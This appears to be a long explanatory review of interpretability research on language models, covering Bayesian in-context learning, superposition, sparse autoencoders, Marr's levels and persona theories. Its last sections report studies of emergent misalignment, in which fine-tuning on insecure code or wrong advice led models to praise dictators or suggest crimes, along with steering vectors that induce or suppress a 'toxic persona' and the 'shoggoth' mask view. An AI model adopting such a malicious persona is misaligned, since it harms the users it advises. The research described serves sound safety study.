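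Two layers were not enough when the labels changed from one sequence to the next. On a smaller board with 16 squares, two-layer networks had errors of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 tokens, slightly worse than a Bayesian forecaster that ignored columns and rows (0.124). Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040, close to the best possible 0.038.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also reports accurate forecasts from 45 networks with 4,051 weights each. But the researchers kept whichever version of each network came closest to the exact Bayesian forecasts on validation data, so they partly selected for this accuracy.

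Transformers can depart from Bayesian predictions in a regular way when prompts differ in length from the training sequences. *Universal priors* reports that a network trained on sequences of length *n* and tested on another length weights each observation by roughly *n* divided by the new length. If the same rule held for coins, a network trained on four tosses would treat six heads in eight as three heads in four. It would give the next toss a 0.67 probability of heads, whereas the Bayesian probability is 0.70.

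### Gradient descent inside the network

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues proposed algorithms that a transformer might use to learn from its prompt. According to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by von Oswald and colleagues, the network runs gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Training uses the same kind of procedure to set a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change.

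Suppose each example is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *y* is an unknown slope times *x* plus some noise. Slopes near zero are the most likely beforehand, and the noise has the same variance as the slopes. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is

Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 1)

For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the Bayesian estimate of the slope is 10/6, or about 1.67. The points lie exactly on a line with slope 2, but the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. One step of gradient descent from a slope of zero, with a learning rate of 1/6, gives 1/6 × Σ*xy*, which is also 10/6.

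A layer of attention can carry out this step. To predict *y* for a new *x*, it has to add up the *y* values of the earlier examples, each multiplied by its own *x*, the new *x* and the learning rate. Attention without the usual softmax can compute this sum exactly, and further layers can take further steps. Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks and report strong evidence that the networks learned this construction.

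How closely one gradient step matches the Bayesian estimate depends on the examples. Every step in the table uses the same learning rate and lowers the sum of the squared error and a penalty for large slopes. The penalty corresponds to the prior.

| Examples in the prompt | Bayesian slope | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
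| (1, 2) twice | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| (2, 4) twice | 1.78 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

A researcher who used only the first prompt couldn't distinguish the two methods. On the other prompts, one step gives a different answer from the Bayesian one, but the difference shrinks as the number of steps grows. A network could also remove the difference by choosing the learning rate to suit the examples. With a single slope, one step at a rate of 1/(Σ*x*² + 1) always gives the Bayesian estimate.

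Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can therefore be compatible explanations, because the Bayesian account is a claim at Marr's computational level and gradient descent is one algorithm for computing or approximating the Bayesian answer. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs a transformer that uses gradient descent to find the mean and variance of the Bayesian forecast for an unknown curve, then turns these into probabilities. The construction proves that a transformer can do this, but not that training generally produces one that does.

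Feder and Urbanke suggest that in their networks, by contrast, attention collects the relevant counts and the next step turns them into a forecast. For a coin of unknown bias, the network would count heads and tails, then estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). They leave it to others to test this hypothesis inside the network.

Most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from small transformers trained on regression problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) credits the work of Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues, and describes its networks as trained on random instances of linear regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen and colleagues doubt that the finding carries over to language models trained on ordinary text. One reason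 for doubt is that a gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, whereas reordering the examples often changes a language model's predictions. This form of gradient descent explains that sensitivity no better than the Bayesian account does.

### Why matching forecasts may not be enough

Two Bayesian forecasters can also make the same average forecasts while holding different beliefs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with prices. Somebody buys one apple and one pear for a total of 1. A forecaster who thinks most prices are moderate will conclude that each fruit costs about 0.5. One who thinks many goods are free will conclude that one fruit costs about 1 and the other nothing, but won't know which. Both forecasters' average prediction is 0.5 for each fruit and 0 for the difference in price,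 but the second thinks the difference is probably about 1 or −1.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) checks whether a network's uncertainty about the next token matches the exact Bayesian uncertainty at every position. This is an even weaker test than comparing forecasts, because forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for heads are equally uncertain.

Aswadi and colleagues recover a network's beliefs from the text it generates. They give a network trained on coins of every bias a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses and let it generate a long continuation. The share of heads in the completed sequence is one sample from the network's belief about the coin's bias. Repeating this many times gives the full distribution, which closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. With an empty prompt, the same method recovers the prior.

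This method works only if the network's forecasts are roughly consistent in the way Falck and colleagues tested. Aswadi and colleagues can't verify this for trained transformers. On one unfamiliar regression prompt, the recovered beliefs matched neither the memorising nor the generalising forecast, and Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

### Belief states in the activations

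Shai and colleagues used the Bayesian account to make a prediction about a network's internals. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), they trained transformers on text from sources that move at random between hidden states. The current state determines which tokens are likely. A Bayesian forecaster sees only the tokens, so it has to keep track of the probability of each state.

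With three hidden states, these probabilities are three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For one of the sources, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. They found a linear projection onto a plane in which the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. A linear projection can only rotate, stretch and flatten the activations, so it is unlikely to have created the intricate pattern. Finding this pattern is better evidence for the Bayesian account than matching forecasts, because few other accounts would have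 led anyone to look for a fractal.

The projection shows that the beliefs are present in the activations, but not that the network uses them. The researchers also had to know the correct beliefs beforehand to find the projection. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsilvodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a language model acts like a Bayesian, whether its activations represent the right beliefs, whether those beliefs affect its answers, and whether it gets from beliefs to answers as a Bayesian would.

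The task is to recommend one of three flights to a user over five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. One version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users actually chose. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and the other version 69%. The original model's agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

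The researchers read approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both versions. They fed these beliefs into an explicit Bayesian calculation to see how well a perfect reasoner would do with them. The version that had learned from the ideal assistant did about as well as its beliefs allowed, while the other version's activations contained more information than it used. Copying beliefs from the better version into the other one improved its recommendations, but not to the better version's level. Changing the beliefs inside the better version only partly changed its recommendations, and no single token or layer accounted for the effect. So a model can act largely like a Bayesian even if Bayes' rule describes its internal steps only approximately.

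### Can a Bayesian explanation fit anything?

When a language model's forecasts differ from the expected ones, a defender of the Bayesian account can often find another prior that fits them. The defender can also change the assumptions about how the data arise, for example by allowing the coin to change between flips.

Psychologists had already had this debate about people. In 2011, Jones and Love warned against "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and recommended a more enlightened version. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) extended the criticism to any approach that calls human judgments optimal once the data are known. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that analysts can alter the priors, likelihoods and goals until the model fits, making the model unfalsifiable. They added that Bayesian theories rarely predict better than simpler ones,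 and that many of the constraints on thought come from biology and how the mind processes information.

Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that nobody holds the extreme view. They said Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and the environment, and do compare competing models. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, objected that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the aims of Bayesian modelling and had not tested it against specific alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues held that showing a solution is optimal supports a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis answered that in practice, modellers also treat a good fit as evidence that people are close to optimal.

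The charge that the Bayesian account is unfalsifiable mostly doesn't apply to networks trained on data that researchers generated themselves. Nobody knows all the experience behind a person's prior, but Feder and Urbanke set their networks' prior when they wrote the program that generated the training sequences. Their predictions could have failed, as happened when Raventós and colleagues' networks were predicted to memorise their training tasks but stopped doing so once there were enough tasks.

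The Bayesian account also fares better against simpler theories. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, the network had to forecast what would follow a token that had not appeared earlier in the sequence. A simple rule based on how often each token had occurred lost 0.211 bits compared with the exact Bayesian forecast, while the transformer lost only 0.012. But Bowers and Davis's point about processing still holds. The Bayesian account did not predict that two layers would be too few when the labels changed between sequences, and Feder and Urbanke had to train larger networks to find out how many were enough.

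Large language models are closer to the human case, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for the text they learned from. Gupta and colleagues partly limited their own freedom by measuring each model's prior before showing it any tosses, but they chose the discount γ afterwards to fit the forecasts. The shift-cipher experiments of McCoy and colleagues are a better example to follow. They used rough facts about which ciphers are common on the Internet to predict that GPT-4 would decode those ciphers more accurately, and the experiments could have proved them wrong.

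## Do features and circuits form a level of their own?

Features and circuits lie between single weights and a whole algorithm, but they probably don't form a new level. Most explanations that use them fit within Marr's algorithmic level, which covers representations as well as steps. The best candidate for something outside that level is the way a network packs many features into few neurons, because this can cause errors that a list of steps doesn't predict and that don't depend on any particular weights.

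### A test for a separate level

You can describe a car in more or less detail, but this doesn't mean the car has several levels. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, contrasts this with economics. Prices tend to rise when buyers want more of something than sellers have, whether people pay with coins or codes sent over a network. Someone who could describe only the movement of metal and electrons could not find this law.

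Kersten, West and Brook quote Pylyshyn's 1984 test in *Leveling the Field*. If one vocabulary cannot express a system's principles of operation but a more abstract one can, there is at least a preliminary case for an independent level.

One of Pylyshyn's examples shows how hard the test can be to apply. A pocket calculator's answer is sometimes off by one in the last digit because its registers hold only so many digits. A calculator that keeps four digits gives 1/3 as 0.3333, and three times that as 0.9999. The electronics don't explain this, since calculators made of different parts can have registers of the same size. The program may not explain it either. Pylyshyn places such facts between his symbolic and physical levels but does not list a fourth level for them.

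This test alone is too easy to pass, because anyone who searches billions of activations will find patterns that can be described in a convenient vocabulary. A description should also let us predict what happens when we change the parts of the system it describes. For example, someone who knows about a calculator's registers can predict that shortening them will make it lose digits sooner. For trained networks, causal abstraction is one way to check this.

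### Five features in two neurons

Neurons were the obvious first choice of unit for interpretability researchers, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space. This works because only a few features are active at a time.

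Suppose a network represents five features with two neurons, and the features' directions are spaced 72 degrees apart round a circle. Later layers read a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If one feature is active with strength 1, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the other two are negative. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network correctly identifies the active feature, although neither neuron stands for any one feature.

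If the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active, their directions add up to an arrow of length 0.62 pointing at 72 degrees, where a third feature lies. The readout is 0.62 for this inactive feature and 0.19 for each of the two active ones, so the network gets all three wrong.

We could not predict this error from a list of the five features and what the network does with each. We could calculate it from the weights, but it doesn't depend on their exact values. If we rotated all five directions together, along with the weights that read them, the same pairs would still fail. We can also predict that an intervention, giving each feature its own neuron, would remove the error. The geometry of features therefore passes both tests, just as register size does.

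Packing five features into two numbers is a choice of representation, like the choice between Arabic and binary numerals. Marr put such choices on the algorithmic level, so the packing isn't a strong argument for adding a level to his.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, then approximately rebuilds the original activations from it. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used autoencoders that turn 2,304 activations from Gemma 2 2B into 73,728 numbers, of which 80 to 320 are typically nonzero. Researchers often call each number in the longer list a latent, which avoids assuming that it matches a feature the network uses. Each latent has its own direction, and the rebuilt activations are the sum of these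 directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

The standard training objective is to minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the latents' values)

The second term pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active, or have a language model do so.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on one prompt. Anthropic's researchers built such graphs from their readable substitute for Claude to find the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt and each likely output, and its arrows show how much one node contributes to another. The researchers keep the attention proportions fixed at the values the network computed for that prompt, so each feature's contribution is its activation times the strength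 of its connection. A feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Extra nodes stand for what the substitute fails to reproduce, and the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least.

A graph covers a single prompt, while the Clock algorithm describes what a network does with every pair of numbers. One graph is therefore not yet a regularity in Pylyshyn's sense. Claude's 6-plus-9 features come closer, because an intervention showed that they perform the same addition when Claude predicts publication dates.

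### Are features natural units?

The 6-plus-9 result is good evidence for one group of features, but work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by its internal parts, usually rests on broader assumptions. He et al. list three: that features are the fundamental units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that features and circuits are universal across models. The third already looks doubtful, because GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete the same sentences.

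Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible units. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Adding a latent should improve the reconstructed activations if it carries information the smaller autoencoder lacks, and make them worse if it repeats information already there.

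In one autoencoder, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the autoencoder half its size. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, while the larger one's rose by only 0.29. So the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

The larger autoencoders had a different problem, caused by the training objective. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the second term of the objective is 2λ. A larger autoencoder can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations. A single "blue square" latent with a value of 1.41 then rebuilds the activations equally well and lowers the second term to 1.41λ, so training favours it, although it adds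 no information.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the study covered only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

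These results are evidence against a canonical set of features, but a level doesn't need one. The law of supply and demand holds whether economists treat bread as one good or divide it into rye and white. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, which is reasonable as long as the latents at that size support reliable predictions.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about this. They made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. When every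 feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions or activation patterns they had partly fixed at random, and found that the scores were close.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
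| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise edits to the network | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The random versions could still learn a good deal. In one design, training could move a direction in a 2,304-dimensional space as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length is at right angles to the starting point. Because the random versions could learn this much, the comparison doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless, only that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

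Average scores can also hide bad latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents contributing most to the activations are the least interpretable and the most likely to duplicate one another. Even in autoencoders with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders.

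Rare latents are also hard to check, because a random sample often misses the tokens that activate them. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of including a token that activates it, so a label that mentions only Socrates would usually pass.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

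Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers, while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

They removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, and some patterns shared by many transistors matched the chip's clock signal. But none of this got them close to an engineer's explanation, which is that the chip fetches instructions from memory, holds numbers in registers and combines them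 in an arithmetic unit.

A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" even passes a careless version of the intervention test, because the game fails whenever someone removes the transistor. The label is poor because it doesn't help predict anything new, whereas someone who knows that the transistor belongs to the circuit for adding can predict which other programs will fail without it. Similarly, labelling a latent by the texts that activate it most is a start, but the label is much more useful if it lets us predict the result of an intervention on a different kind of text, as the 6-plus-9 label did.

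Pylyshyn describes a different way to be misled. A box sends out electrical pulses. When a single pulse and a double pulse appear side by side, the double one nearly always comes first, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, where the single pulse is *e*, the double pulse is *i*, and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box transmitted French instead, the regularity would disappear, even though the box had not changed.

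Sparse autoencoders carry a similar risk because researchers train them on activations from a particular collection of text. In the artificial tests, the autoencoders recovered mostly common features, so their latents may reflect which topics are frequent in that text as much as how the network works.

### Level 1.5

Other researchers have proposed middle levels for minds and brains. Peacocke's *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986) proposes a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. An explanation at this level identifies the information a system draws on to compute a function, but not the steps it takes.

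Two networks that add modulo 113 show why this is useful. One has memorised every sum, and the other gives each number a position on a circle. They compute the same function from different information. Changing one stored sum in the first network would make one answer wrong, while moving the number 5 to a different position in the second would make all 225 sums that include a 5 wrong. This prediction holds for both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms, so we don't need to know which one the network runs.

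Level 1.5 therefore passes both tests when we compare it with the computational level. It is not separate from the algorithmic level in the same way, since it describes what a class of algorithms has in common, as Clark's competence models do. But it is a good description of most work on features, which aims to find out what information a network uses before anyone knows all the steps.

### Sampling

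Griffiths, Vul and Sanborn (2012), in *Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, suggest using the Monte Carlo principle, which is to estimate probabilities from random samples, to link an ideal Bayesian solution to the processes that approximate it. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, turn this into a method. They start from the ideal solution without computational limits, then assume a basic operation, such as drawing one sample, and a penalty for each use. They derive the best strategy under those assumptions and compare it with what people do.

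After three heads in four tosses, the coin is probably biased towards heads, and the chance of heads next is 0.76. Always betting on heads is best and wins 76% of the time. Someone who imagines one toss and bets on the result will win about 64% of the time, and someone who imagines three and goes with the majority will win about 69%. If a win is worth 1 point and each imagined toss subtracts 0.03 points, the two extra tosses add 0.05 points and subtract 0.06, so one sample is better than three. This would explain why a person might bet on heads only about three quarters of the time, which looks irrational if we consider only the ideal solution.

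Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman describe the results as levels between the computational and the algorithmic, and they expect a series of them, each with more realistic limits. Some of the regularities hold for many sampling algorithms. For instance, small samples can make the order of the evidence matter when it shouldn't. But each level in the series describes a class of algorithms by their basic operations, so the levels are best seen as finer divisions of Marr's second level. Griffiths and his colleagues point out that several older schemes, including Pylyshyn's, also split this level by separating an algorithm from the architecture that runs it.

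A transformer doesn't draw random samples while it computes its probabilities, so the idea needs adapting. The closest counterpart may be the gradient descent that small transformers seem to run on their prompts, where the number of steps corresponds to the number of samples a person draws.

### Representation spaces

Barack and Krakauer (2021) distinguish two traditions in neuroscience. One explains thought by the connections between particular neurons. The other explains it by the spaces in which whole populations of neurons represent things, and by movements within and between those spaces. They call this second tradition Hopfieldian, after the physicist John Hopfield. Representation engineering comes from the Hopfieldian tradition, according to He and colleagues. Zou and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method, find a direction for a concept such as honesty by comparing a language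 model's activations on contrasting prompts. They then add or subtract the direction to change what the model writes.

Descriptions of this kind do well on the vocabulary test. Shai and colleagues described the belief states in a transformer's activations as points in a triangle without mentioning neurons or attention heads. The intervention test is harder to pass. If adding an honesty direction to a model's activations changes what the model writes, then the direction matters, but the change may come from something other than honesty, such as greater caution. A stronger test would be to predict which answers will change and which will stay the same.

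Researchers disagree about where features and circuits belong among Marr's levels. Vilas and colleagues treat neurons, circuits and paths through representation spaces as different degrees of abstraction within the implementational level. Davies and Khakzar instead divide research at Marr's algorithmic level into two kinds, one studying what a network represents and the other what it does with those representations. Their division is more useful here, because a direction in activation space that stands for honesty is a representation by Marr's own definition, whichever neurons carry it. A description of the wiring that produces the direction is implementational, and becomes algorithmic once someone can say what operation the wiring performs.

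So the choice between spaces and wiring is mostly a choice of where to start, though they are useful for different things. Wiring helps most with a narrow task such as adding two numbers, where one can follow each step. A direction for honesty applies to the model's answers on many subjects, so it is more like a trait of a persona than a step in a calculation.

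## Is there a level of personas and attitudes between mechanism and agent?

Personas are a better candidate for a separate level than features or circuits, but Marr's and Dennett's frameworks together can probably account for them. To predict a text, a language model has to infer what sort of author is writing it, and that inference belongs to Marr's computational level. We can then use the intentional stance to predict what such an author would write. Beliefs and goals inside the network are harder to establish, because researchers can often find what a network represents without being able to tell whether the representation works as a belief or as a goal.

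### Characters and the network that writes them

Several writers have described language models as able to work out what a character wants, and write its lines, without wanting the same thing. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Janus argued in *Simulators* that GPT is a simulator, which can produce agents as well as things that are not agents. Similarly, the laws of physics govern both people and rocks, and the fact that people have goals doesn't mean that the laws do. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier writers on AI safety had divided future AIs into agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus thought that GPT was none of these.

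Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They consider it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to the chatbot, but a character it plays can appear to have them if the role-play is convincing. They add that the distinction matters less once a chatbot can send emails, because a character that only pretends to act for itself can still affect the world.

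Kulveit (2024), in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, distinguishes a surface layer of quick, generic responses, a character layer, and a predictive ground layer that models the whole conversation, including the user. These are not layers of the network. If a user says life seems pointless, the surface layer produces standard advice about seeking help. If the user then asks for a philosophical perspective, the character layer takes over and the answer becomes more individual. Kulveit thinks the character stays consistent mostly because responses that don't fit it are improbable. He based the three-layer model on long experience of talking to language models, particularly Claude, and not on experiments.

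In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state the idea in a way that allows predictions. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

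This resembles the network that infers a coin's bias from a few tosses, except that the hidden fact is now the kind of author who wrote the text. Suppose that 90% of the programmers in the training text are competent and honest, 9% are careless and 1% are malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the three groups leave a security hole with probability 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for each kind of author.

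| Programmer | Before any example | After one insecure answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 60% | 50% |
| Malicious | 1% | 20% | 50% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three programmers would have written it, so the examples would not change the probabilities.

### Insecure code and dictators

Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2025, before Marks and colleagues wrote their account. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to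 eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the examples imply about the Assistant. They also cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century character might.

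Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Each set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

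The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than 6,000 written answers, and they suggest that the training may have drawn on something already in the model. Before this training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, but afterwards it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

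### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues then looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text like GPT-4o's pretraining data, and recorded how active each of its 2.1 million latents was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased the most, by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. Ten of these latents had the most control over misalignment.

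The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

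The persona explanation does well on the first test for a separate level, which is whether a description captures a regularity that lower-level descriptions miss. Insecure Python and bad advice about brakes have little in common as text, but the same sort of person might write both. A researcher who had only a list of the neurons that changed would have had no reason to ask the model about dictators.

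The second test is whether the description predicts the effects of changing the system, and the results are more mixed. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers, as one would expect from a sarcastic character. But steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, and no fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours matched the effects of any single latent. So the models have not all adopted the same persona, and a short label like "toxic" leaves out much of how they behave.

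Wang and colleagues largely reversed the effect by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code. So the habit of writing insecure code can partly outlast the malicious character, and an account based only on the character would leave this out.

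### Were the characters there before?

The persona account assumes that the characters exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the characters' origin in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers traced these features to a million web documents of the kind used for training and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

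In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found "persona vectors", directions in activation space for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Instructions, examples in the prompt and training all moved the model along these same directions, which supports the view that training picks out a character much as a prompt does. Lu and colleagues, also in 2025, found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It was already present in the networks before their assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

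Nadaf tested the assumption by looking for the persona before any misaligned training. He ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the described speaker. He reduced these differences to four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

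Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had little effect. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The second result is less impressive because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, giving bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise from.

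Nadaf's results also don't fit the simple Bayesian story well. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with a stated educational purpose. But after 375 steps, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the version without that purpose. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and the table of programmers can't explain it. The evidence comes from one author and one fairly small model, and GPT-4o, which is larger, may be better at using the stated purpose.

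Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on something already in the model, but it doesn't show that this something is a character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct and does not just move the Assistant towards a villain. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the voices of many characters exactly as it did before fine-tuning. If the Assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, a change in the Assistant's character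 would be enough to explain emergent misalignment. If the malice disappeared, the collapse would look more important.

### Agency outside the character

If the Assistant's personality fully explained the system's behavior, anyone who understood that personality could predict what the system would do. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it does. One extreme view is that the network is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own.

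They describe an experiment that counts against the second view in its strictest form. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask for help with a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, for a program to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the network has to continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the harmless task appeared across 50 variations that changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

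There is no reason to expect a pure text predictor to favour heads. But the result doesn't require an agent behind the Assistant persona, since the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues accept that their observations don't show which view is right.

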